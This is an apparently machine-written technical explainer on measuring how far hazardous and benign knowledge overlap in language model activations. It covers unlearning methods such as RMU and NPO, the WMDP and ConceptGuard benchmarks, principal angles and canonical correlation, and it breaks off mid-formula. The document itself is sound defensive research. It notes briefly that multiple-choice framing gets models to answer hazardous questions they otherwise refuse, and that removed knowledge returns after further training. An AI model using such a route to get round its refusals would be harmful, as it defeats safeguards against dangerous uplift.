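# Measuring How Far Dangerous and Benign Knowledge Overlap Inside Neural Networks

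## Dangerous and benign knowledge in a trained network

A large language model acquires much of the science and engineering in textbooks, papers and code by learning to predict them. Part of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Researchers have built methods for removing the harmful part after training, called unlearning, but these methods tend to damage some benign knowledge too. The amount of damage should depend on how far the two kinds of knowledge overlap inside the network. Measuring that overlap mostly involves geometric comparisons between the internal states the network produces on dangerous text and those it produces on benign text.

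A medical student might ask how gene therapy uses a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, while someone else might ask how to modify a virus to make it more harmful. Both answers draw on the same virology, including how a virus enters a cell, what its genes do, and what happens when a laboratory changes them. Only the second question calls for hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone cause serious harm, but a model that answers the first well already has much of the groundwork for the second. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduces a test of hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) included research on viral vectors, the modified viruses used in gene therapy, among their hazardous topics while acknowledging its large benefits for medicine.

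### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every piece of the input into a list of $d$ numbers, called its activation, and the next layer receives only these lists. In a mid-sized open model, $d$ is a few thousand. An activation is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the $d$ numbers.

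The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent properties of their input as directions in this space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put it in a form one can calculate with. A feature is any numerical property of a text, such as whether it is a question or whether it is about dogs. If a text $\ell$ has features with values $z_1(\ell), \dots, z_m(\ell)$, its activation is the weighted sum

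$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. They separate this from a further claim, that one can read each feature back with a linear probe: a vector $b_i$ whose inner product with the activation comes out close to $z_i(\ell)$.

The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds an argument from how networks work. Most of a network's computation is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction, but not if it has a more complicated form.

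A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, which seems far too few for everything a language model represents. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions along directions that are only almost at right angles. In one of their toy networks, five features had to share two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, spread out like the points of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature also slightly affects the readings of its neighbours. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active in any one text, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough to store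 all of them and read each back linearly. For fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

They also warn anyone measuring overlap that two features can have strongly correlated directions and still be perfectly readable, as long as each feature's probe is nearly at right angles to the *other* feature's direction. Suppose feature 1 lies along $(1, 0)$ and feature 2 lies 30 degrees away, along $(0.87, 0.5)$. The probes $(1, -1.73)$ and $(0, 2)$ then recover each feature with no contamination from the other. These probes are twice as long as the feature directions, so they also double any noise in the activation. A small angle between hazardous and benign directions therefore makes the two harder to tell apart, but not impossible.

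A large angle is also weak evidence, because even randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) records this objection to earlier claims that networks keep unrelated concepts orthogonal.

The hypothesis holds only in part. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, has clear counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well over a useful range. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the definition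 of the feature. Their best example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece or white piece" were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. The information was there, but not under the description the researchers first tried. Similarly, "hazardous" is a description people apply to text, and a network may not have a direction for it.

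The survey also reports that researchers found linear representations for relations that appear often in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. This may matter here because the most dangerous details are presumably rare in training text too.

Some features, such as those that form a circle, need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) therefore restates superposition with features that can have several dimensions. A body of text on virology activates many features, so researchers summarise it with a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. They compare two subspaces by their principal angles, the successive smallest angles between them.

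### Where the overlap can lie

Unlearning studies use a collection of text to represent each kind of knowledge. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Adjacent knowledge is benign knowledge close in subject to the forget set, such as general medicine when the target is dangerous biology. Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure, and the term has at least four meanings.

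Entanglement in the text is shared vocabulary and subject matter, which one can measure without a network. It is a poor guide to the other kinds of entanglement. Computer security and biology both use the word "virus" but have little else in common, while a paper and its translation can contain the same knowledge but share hardly any words.

Entanglement in activations means that the two sets of text produce activations along the same directions at a given layer.

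Entanglement in gradients describes how changing the network's weights to affect one kind of knowledge also affects the other. The gradient of a text's prediction loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients on the forget and retain sets, a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_f$ makes the model worse at the forget set and changes the loss on the retain set by about $\eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$. When the two gradients point the same way, the step makes the model worse at both.

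Entanglement in weights means that the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, support both dangerous and benign knowledge. One older removal method, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks parameters that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. When Li and colleagues tried it on the model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 50.2%, and accuracy on general knowledge fell further, from 58.1% to 40.7%. This result would be expected if few parameters supported only hazardous knowledge, but the method came from image classification and may be poorly suited to language models.

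### Knowing and complying

A chat model may know the answer to a dangerous question and still refuse to give it, because developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) showed this by comparing open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*. Models often refused the open-ended versions, but they almost never refused the multiple-choice versions and answered them about as accurately as the questions they never refused in either form. A refusal is weak evidence about what a model knows. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant direction in activation space.

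Knowledge and behaviour also respond differently to training. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, cite evidence that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, leaves the places where a network stores facts largely unchanged but shifts its refusal directions substantially. They then tried to reduce a behaviour, toxic language, with a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge. It cut toxicity by only 2 to 3%, while an objective they designed for the purpose cut it by 6 to 24%. A refusal direction is therefore not a hazardous-knowledge direction, and measurements of overlap between dangerous and benign knowledge do not carry over to overlap between harmful and harmless behaviour.

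### Three methods of removal

In principle, the cleanest way to remove knowledge from a model is to train a new one without the forget set. Retraining is too expensive for most purposes, so researchers adjust the existing model instead.

Gradient ascent is the most direct approach. It changes the weights to raise the prediction loss on the forget set, where ordinary training would lower it, in the hope of reversing the original learning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent alone leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which general ability drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish. The loss has no upper limit, and the steps do not shrink once the model has stopped predicting the forget set.

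Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is their repair. It replaces the gradient-ascent objective with

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $r$ is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This weight equals 1 at the start and falls towards zero as the model loses the answer, so the pushing stops by itself. On a benchmark of 200 invented authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when removing half of them, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

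Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which picks a layer and a random direction $\mathbf{u}$. It then trains the model to move that layer's activations on the forget set towards a long vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$, which the later layers cannot use. A second term in the objective keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. If the two sets use the same directions, the two terms conflict, so overlap in activations is an obvious candidate for predicting RMU's side effects. RMU is also known to be vulnerable to relearning. Further training on the forget set brought back the removed cybersecurity knowledge.

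### Yardsticks, and what an average can hide

The usual measure of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. WMDP is a proxy because its makers left out the most sensitive material and asked about its precursors, neighbours and components. A low score is a fair sign that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but a high score does not show that the model could help build a weapon, because that also takes reasoning. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biosecurity questions too sensitive to publish. It scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after RMU.

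Researchers usually measure a model's other knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. They consider a removal method successful if WMDP accuracy falls to near 25% and MMLU accuracy doesn't change. RMU did very well by that standard, but its results look weaker when the MMLU scores are broken down by subject.

| Accuracy before → after RMU (%) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
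|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

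Yi-34B lost 2 points overall but 35 in virology, where it then did no better than guessing. The overall score averages dozens of subjects, so a large drop in two of them barely changes it.

The choice of retain set could also explain the results in the virology column, so they don't prove that dangerous and benign virology are inseparable. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles, so the training did little to preserve introductory virology. They had also collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing, but set them aside because RMU worked better with a retain set unlike the forget set. They thought the closer material made the model relearn what it was supposed to lose, which itself looks like entanglement. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses Wikitext as its only retain set alongside the WMDP forget sets, with MMLU to check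 what survives.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, object that such tests never cover both the harmful and benign uses of the same concept. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign queries over 68 concepts. One cybersecurity pair, for example, contains a request for a script that steals user data and a question about how to protect such data. They first trained models on answers to both kinds of query, then applied removal methods, and had another language model grade the results from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and for helpfulness. They measure contextual separation as helpfulness minus harmfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.14 for gradient ascent, 0.24 for a variant of NPO and 0.31 for RMU, compared with 0.62 for a reference model trained only on the benign answers.

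ConceptGuard comes closer to the student's problem than MMLU does, but it has limits. It leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so its harms are more on the scale of fraud and disinformation. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, so a method could exploit the difference in style. ConceptGuard also scores only behaviour. Kale and Harris trained a model simply to refuse the harmful prompts, and it reached 0.43, ahead of every removal method, but they didn't test whether the knowledge was gone.

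## Principal angles between subspaces

Principal angles extend the idea of the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. Two subspaces have as many principal angles as the smaller one has dimensions. The usual score for how far a model uses the same directions for dangerous and benign text is an average over these angles. The score is easy to compute, but it depends on choices that can move the result from almost no overlap to almost complete overlap.

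### From text to subspaces

The researcher runs the model on each passage and records one activation, either at a single token or averaged over several. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, recorded the last generated token at every layer for 5,000 prompts from each dataset. Each body of text then has $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\mu$, and either of two matrices can summarise them:

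$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top} = M - \mu\mu^{\top}.$$

The second-moment matrix $M$ describes how far the activations lie from the origin in each direction, and the covariance matrix $C$ describes how far they lie from their mean. Each matrix has $d$ orthogonal eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each eigenvector is the average squared distance along it.

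Keeping all $d$ directions would make the comparison useless. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that activations only approximately span a low-dimensional subspace. With enough passages, small fluctuations reach every direction, so any two bodies of text would span the whole space and overlap completely. Researchers therefore keep the directions with the largest eigenvalues until these make up at least a chosen fraction $\eta$ of the sum of all eigenvalues. This fraction is called the energy threshold. If the eigenvalues are 60, 25, 10 and 5, a threshold of 0.8 keeps two directions and a threshold of 0.95 keeps three. The kept unit-length directions become the columns of a matrix $Q$.

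The vectors can also be differences between activations. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) paired WMDP questions with benign rewrites on the same topic and took their directions from the difference between the two activations. The subtraction cancels much of what the two questions share, such as ordinary virology. The remaining subspace represents whatever makes a question hazardous, so it should overlap less with benign knowledge than a subspace for hazardous text as a whole.

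### Computing the angles

Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, define the principal angles one at a time. The first, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the pair that formed the first, and so on until the smaller subspace runs out:

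$$\cos\theta_k = \max_{u,\,v}\; u^{\top}v, \qquad \|u\|=\|v\|=1,\quad u \perp u_1,\dots,u_{k-1},\quad v \perp v_1,\dots,v_{k-1}.$$

The angles can be computed without this search. Any unit vectors in the first and second subspaces can be written as $u = Q_A y$ and $v = Q_B z$, with $y$ and $z$ also unit vectors. Their inner product is $y^{\top}(Q_A^{\top}Q_B)\,z$. Its largest possible value is the largest singular value of the matrix $S = Q_A^{\top}Q_B$. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular axes.) Björck and Golub prove that the remaining singular values are the cosines of the remaining angles.

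In three dimensions, let the first subspace be the plane spanned by $e_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1,0)$. Let the second be the plane spanned by $e_1$ and $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Taking the inner product of each vector in the first pair with each vector in the second gives

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 1 and ½, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share the direction $e_1$ and meet along it at 60 degrees.

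Rounding can spoil very small angles when they are computed from their cosines, which are all close to 1. The cosine of 1 degree, for example, is 0.9998. Björck and Golub avoid this by computing the sines instead. They also show that if some of the vectors that define a subspace are nearly redundant, a small error in the data can rotate the subspace a lot and make the angles unreliable. Directions with tiny eigenvalues cause this problem, which is another reason to leave them out.

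### The overlap score and its chance level

Ponkshe and colleagues condense the list of angles into what they call the Mode Subspace Overlap:

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\|S\|_F^2}{\min(k_A, k_B)} = \frac{1}{\min(k_A,k_B)}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i .$$

Here $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the dimensions of the two subspaces, and $\|S\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $S$, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. The overlap score is thus the average squared cosine of the principal angles. It is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when the larger contains the smaller. For example, a 5-dimensional hazardous subspace inside a 500-dimensional benign one scores 1, even though the other 495 dimensions of the benign subspace are orthogonal to it.

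Das and Roy divide by the dimension of the hazardous subspace instead of the smaller dimension, so their score is the average share of a hazardous direction that lies inside the benign subspace. The two formulas agree when the hazardous subspace is smaller, but their score cannot reach 1 when it is larger.

Unrelated subspaces also overlap somewhat. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and a fixed subspace of $k$ dimensions captures $k/d$ of the vector's squared length on average. Adding this up over the $k_A$ directions of a random subspace gives $k_A k_B/d$, and dividing by the smaller dimension leaves the chance level:

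$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MSO}] = \frac{\max(k_A,k_B)}{d}.$$

The two planes in the example have an overlap score of $(1 + \tfrac14)/2 = 0.625$, slightly below the 0.667 expected by chance for two random planes. Two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line, so no pair can score below 0.5. In a $d$-dimensional space, subspaces of dimensions $p$ and $q$ share at least $p+q-d$ directions. Two 455-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space must therefore share at least 142.

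The overlap expected by chance is far smaller when the subspaces are small compared with the space around them. For two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, it is 50/4096, or about 0.012, and even the smallest of the 50 principal angles is typically about 77 degrees.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contains scores from both regimes. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a long list of candidate features, from five random starting points on each of nine models. They then compared the subspaces spanned by one group of features across runs. The first two columns below give their results for four of the models, and the other two columns are calculated from these.

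| Model | Overlap score | Chance | Score ÷ chance | (Score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.761 | 0.686 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.311 | 1.9 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.274 | 0.029 | 9.4 | 0.25 |

Pythia-70M has the highest raw score but is barely above chance, while Pythia-6.9B has the lowest and is at nine times chance. A raw score is therefore nearly meaningless without the two subspace dimensions and $d$. The ratio to chance favours small subspaces because their chance level is close to zero. The last column shows the overlap above chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, and Llama-3.1-8B ranks first on this measure.

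Das and Roy's scores for hazardous and benign knowledge ranged from about 0.19 to 0.32 across three models and three subjects. They capped the benign subspace at 64 dimensions. The vectors they used for Qwen3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the score expected by chance for that model is at most 0.016. The lowest score in their range is about twelve times that.

It is easy to exceed the overlap expected of random subspaces, however, because the formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, while real activations strongly favor some directions. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, studied toxic and inoffensive comments in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had first fine-tuned on such comments. The top 50 directions held 47% of the variance for toxic text and 40% for safe text, compared with the 1.2% expected if variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions.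 If most text concentrates its variance in a similar set of directions, almost any two subjects will overlap well above chance.

Nadaf (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. He ran a 14-billion-parameter model on the same responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. For each of four subject areas, he built a four-dimensional subspace from the resulting differences. These subspaces overlapped across subjects at 0.513, which is 657 times the chance level of 4/5120, but subspaces for writing style, built the same way, overlapped at 0.801. According to Nadaf, style scores high simply because a contrast such as formal against casual looks nearly the same in every subject.

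A more informative baseline for dangerous and benign biology would be the overlap between two benign subjects, such as biology and history. The data also limit how high the measured overlap can be. Splitting a single body of text in half and comparing the halves gives an estimate of this ceiling, which can be well below 1 when the sample is small. Das and Roy set aside 30% of the WMDP questions in each subject for estimating directions, or only about 120 questions for chemistry.

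### What one number leaves out

The smallest angle is the easiest to explain but also to misread. Mandolesi (2021), in *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces*, points out that it is zero whenever two subspaces share any direction, and then gives no further information about how they lie. If two 50-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are orthogonal in the other 49, their smallest angle is 0, but their overlap score is only 0.02. If all 50 angles were 45 degrees, the subspaces would seem much less related by their smallest angle, but their overlap score would be 0.5.

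Averaging also loses information, because a score of 0.5 can come from 50 angles of 45 degrees or from 25 shared directions and 25 orthogonal ones. The difference matters for removing hazardous knowledge. In the second case, one could erase the 25 orthogonal directions, which make up half of the hazardous subspace, without affecting the benign subspace. When every angle is 45 degrees, every hazardous direction has a benign component, so erasing any of them also affects the benign subspace.

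Mandolesi notes that the full list of principal angles completely describes the separation of two subspaces in high dimensions, which no single number does. If two pairs of subspaces have the same dimensions and the same list, some rotation or reflection of the whole space carries one pair onto the other. Mohanty and colleagues report the angles between their 50-dimensional subspaces for toxic and safe comments. About 18 angles were below 30 degrees, about 12 were between 30 and 45, and about 20 were larger. Some directions in the two subspaces were therefore closely aligned and others only loosely, which an average angle would not show.

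### Choices that move the score

**Centring.** The activations of unrelated texts often share a large mean. If this mean accounts for 90% of the total in $M$ for both bodies of text, then with an energy threshold of 0.9 each subspace consists of little more than the mean direction, and the score is close to 1 whatever the texts are about. Ponkshe and colleagues' definition has no centring step, while Mohanty and colleagues subtracted the mean and scaled every activation to the same length.

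Centring the dangerous and benign texts each on their own mean removes any difference between the means, and the line between those means may be the best single direction for telling the two sets apart. Subtracting one pooled mean from both sets doesn't solve this. With equal numbers of passages, the two means then lie on opposite sides of the origin along the same line, and because a subspace has no sign, the direction that separates the sets counts as one they share. Principal angles are the wrong tool for a difference in means, which has to be measured separately.

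**Rank.** The chance level rises in proportion to $k$, the number of directions kept, and at $k = d$ every score is 1. Overlap can also grow with $k$ by more than chance explains. In Mohanty and colleagues' data, the median angle fell from about 58 degrees with two directions to about 37 degrees with 50, where chance overlap is still only 0.012. They attribute this to toxic and safe comments differing most in their leading directions, while later directions increasingly carry features of language that both use. A researcher could therefore report either weak or substantial overlap from the same activations by choosing $k$. Ponkshe and colleagues avoid choosing a single $k$ by plotting the score over a range of energy thresholds, next to the chance level for each.

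Some models have coordinates with values hundreds of times larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, whereas models without them needed hundreds. A subspace chosen to capture a fixed share of the variance can therefore have two dimensions in one model and several hundred in another. The two-dimensional subspace may mostly reflect coordinates that are large for any text, in which case dangerous and benign text will appear to overlap almost completely. Leaving out those coordinates, or fixing the number of dimensions instead of the share of variance, makes the comparison fairer.

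An average over all tokens reflects the subject matter of the whole passage. The last token depends more on what the model is about to produce, so texts can look alike because they call for similar outputs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) computed the overlap between prompts both ways and tested whether it correlated with similar changes in activations after fine-tuning. The paper describes the correlation as strong for the last prompt token.

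Overlap also varies with depth. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, located the subspaces that Llama-3.1-8B uses for sums with months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and found overlap between tasks peaks in particular layers. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, plots the principal angles between different kinds of flattering answer at several layers from 14 to 34. At layer 34, one pair of these kinds shared all their directions. Ponkshe and colleagues average over the layers between 65 and 90% of the way through the network, which gives a stable number but would blur a peak confined to one or two layers.

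The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, and the usual Euclidean one gives every coordinate the same weight. Knyazev and Argentati (2002), in *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product*, extend the computation of principal angles to inner products of the form $u^{\top}Av$, where the matrix $A$ sets the weights. For example, the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles under the Euclidean inner product. If the first coordinate counts four times as much as the second, their inner product is $4 - 1 = 3$, each has length $\sqrt5$, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, makes the same point about sensors, since metres and pixels have no common scale until someone chooses one.

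The coordinates of an activation have no natural scale either. Doubling one coordinate and halving the weights that read it would leave their product unchanged but change the angles. In practice, the choice of geometry can moderately affect the measured overlap. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) measured one overlap in two geometries. From layer 6 to layer 18 of a network, it rose from 0.12 to 0.27 under the Euclidean rule and from 0.08 to 0.33 within the main directions of variation. The second increase was more than 50% larger than the first.

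### Weighting directions by their activity

The overlap score gives equal weight to every direction that passes the energy threshold, regardless of how much variance it carries. Suppose the hazardous text has two directions, one with 99% of its variance and one with 1%. If the benign subspace contains only one of them, the score is 0.5 whichever one it is, even though the benign subspace could contain either 99% or 1% of the hazardous variance.

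*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. It notes that a network does not use all subspaces equally, so two heads can look similar because of directions that hardly any activations occupy. To correct for this, it finds the main axes along which real activations vary and scales each axis by the amount of variation before comparing the heads.

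For two bodies of text, the simplest weighted measure is the fraction of hazardous variance that falls inside the benign subspace,

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(Q_B^{\top} C_A\, Q_B)}{\operatorname{tr}(C_A)},$$

where $C_A$ is the covariance of the hazardous activations, $Q_B$ holds the benign directions, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the variances. It gives 0.01 in the first of the two cases above and 0.99 in the second. Exchanging the two bodies of text gives the fraction of *benign* variance inside the hazardous subspace, which can be very different. If the aim is to erase the hazardous subspace, this second fraction is the more relevant one, because it is the share of benign variation that would go with it. Weighting has a weakness too, since a detail that matters a great deal for a dangerous answer may account for very little of the variance.

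## Canonical correlations and distances between point clouds

Principal angles do not depend on which passage produced which activation. Some datasets, however, match every hazardous query with a benign one on the same topic. For these, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, can measure whether the model's activations on the two versions vary together from topic to topic. Unlearning researchers more often have unmatched texts. They treat the activations from these texts as two clouds of points and measure the distance between the clouds.

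### Correlation across pairs

Suppose there are $n$ pairs. Let row $i$ of a matrix $X$ hold the activation on the benign member of pair $i$, let row $i$ of $Y$ hold the activation on the hazardous member, and subtract its mean from every column. A direction $w$ turns each benign activation into a single number, so $Xw$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per pair. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation obtainable between a list of this kind and one from the hazardous side:

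$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\; \operatorname{corr}(Xw,\, Yv).$$

Each later correlation is the highest obtainable from new lists that are uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

As with principal angles, nobody has to carry out the search. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, start from the covariance matrices $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ of the two sets and the cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XY}$ between them. Multiplying the benign activations by $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$, a step called whitening, gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes all correlation between directions. After the same step on the hazardous side, the canonical correlations are the singular values of

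$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}.$$

Canonical correlations are also cosines of principal angles. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that they are the singular values of $Q_X^{\top}Q_Y$, where the columns of $Q_X$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of $X$, and $Q_Y$ is built the same way from $Y$. This is Björck and Golub's calculation again, applied to different subspaces. The subspaces in the previous section lie in the $d$-dimensional activation space, while these lie in an $n$-dimensional space of samples, because each column of $X$ has one entry per passage. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) likewise describes a neuron as the vector of its responses to every example in a dataset, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons span.

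The two kinds of angle can disagree completely, even with four pairs and two-dimensional activations:

| Pair | Benign | Hazardous, case A | Hazardous, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

In case A, the hazardous activations are the benign ones rotated by 90 degrees. The numbers match within each pair, so the canonical correlation is 1, but the two sets lie along perpendicular directions, so their principal angle is 90 degrees. In case B, both sets lie along the same direction, so the principal angle is 0, but the numbers are uncorrelated across pairs, so the canonical correlation is 0.

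Case A extends to any number of dimensions. Let the benign activations fill a $k$-dimensional subspace, with $2k \le d$, and let $R$ be a rotation that carries this subspace into directions the benign activations do not use. If $y_i = R x_i$ for every pair, then for any benign direction $w$

$$(Rw)\cdot y_i = (Rw)\cdot(Rx_i) = w\cdot x_i .$$

The hazardous list for $Rw$ is identical to the benign list for $w$, so all $k$ canonical correlations are 1, even though all $k$ principal angles are 90 degrees. Erasing the hazardous subspace would leave the benign activations unchanged in this case, but would remove them entirely in case B.

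So canonical correlations cannot replace principal angles for predicting how much erasing directions will harm benign capabilities. A high canonical correlation means that a linear formula could predict part of the model's activation on a hazardous query from its activation on the matching benign one. This tells us something about how the model organises dual-use topics, but it may arise simply because the paired queries share a topic. Both queries in a phishing pair are about phishing, so their activations would vary together in any model that represents topics.

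ConceptGuard provides suitable pairs, since its benign and harmful texts roughly match in concept, length and structure. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also provides them. It has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, and the topic, the kind of help requested and the level of detail stay constant within a set. It also includes four paraphrases of every ambiguous prompt. The correlations between paraphrases would be a useful reference point because they would show how high the values go when only the wording differs.

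### Too few pairs

ConceptGuard's 2,583 pairs sound like plenty, but for a model with 2,560-dimensional activations they are far too few. Centring makes every column of $X$ and $Y$ add up to zero, which confines the columns to 2,582 dimensions of the sample space. If no neuron is redundant, the benign columns span 2,560 of these dimensions, and so do the hazardous columns. By the rule from the previous section, the two spans must then share at least

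$$2560 + 2560 - 2582 = 2538$$

directions. At least 2,538 of the 2,560 canonical correlations are exactly 1, whatever the queries are about, and random numbers in place of activations would give the same result.

The chance level from the previous section also applies here, with $d$ replaced by $n-1$, the dimension of the centred sample space. For unrelated activations, the average squared canonical correlation is about $d/(n-1)$, or 0.991 here. Lowering it to 0.05 at this width would take about 51,000 pairs. With OpenSafeIntent's 115 sets, the centred sample space has only 114 dimensions, so a layer with 114 or more independent neurons spans it and every correlation is 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any similarity measure unchanged by invertible linear transformations of the activations, such as CCA, gives the same value for every layer at least as wide as the number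 of examples.

Raghu and colleagues' method, SVCCA, first reduces each set to the directions that carry 99% of its variance, then applies CCA to those. In one image classifier, 25 of the directions it found gave almost the same accuracy as the full layer of 512 neurons, so discarding the rest need not reduce accuracy much. But the 99% threshold keeps too many directions for a dataset like ConceptGuard. If it left 1,500 on each side, at least 418 correlations would still have to equal 1. Keeping 50 directions would lower the chance level to about 0.02.

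Morcos and colleagues weight the correlations instead. They compared networks during training with their final versions and found that many canonical directions were still changing long after accuracy had settled. They took these directions to be noise. A plain average counts them as much as the rest and so understates how similar two networks are. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives the $i$-th correlation a weight proportional to

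$$\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle| ,$$

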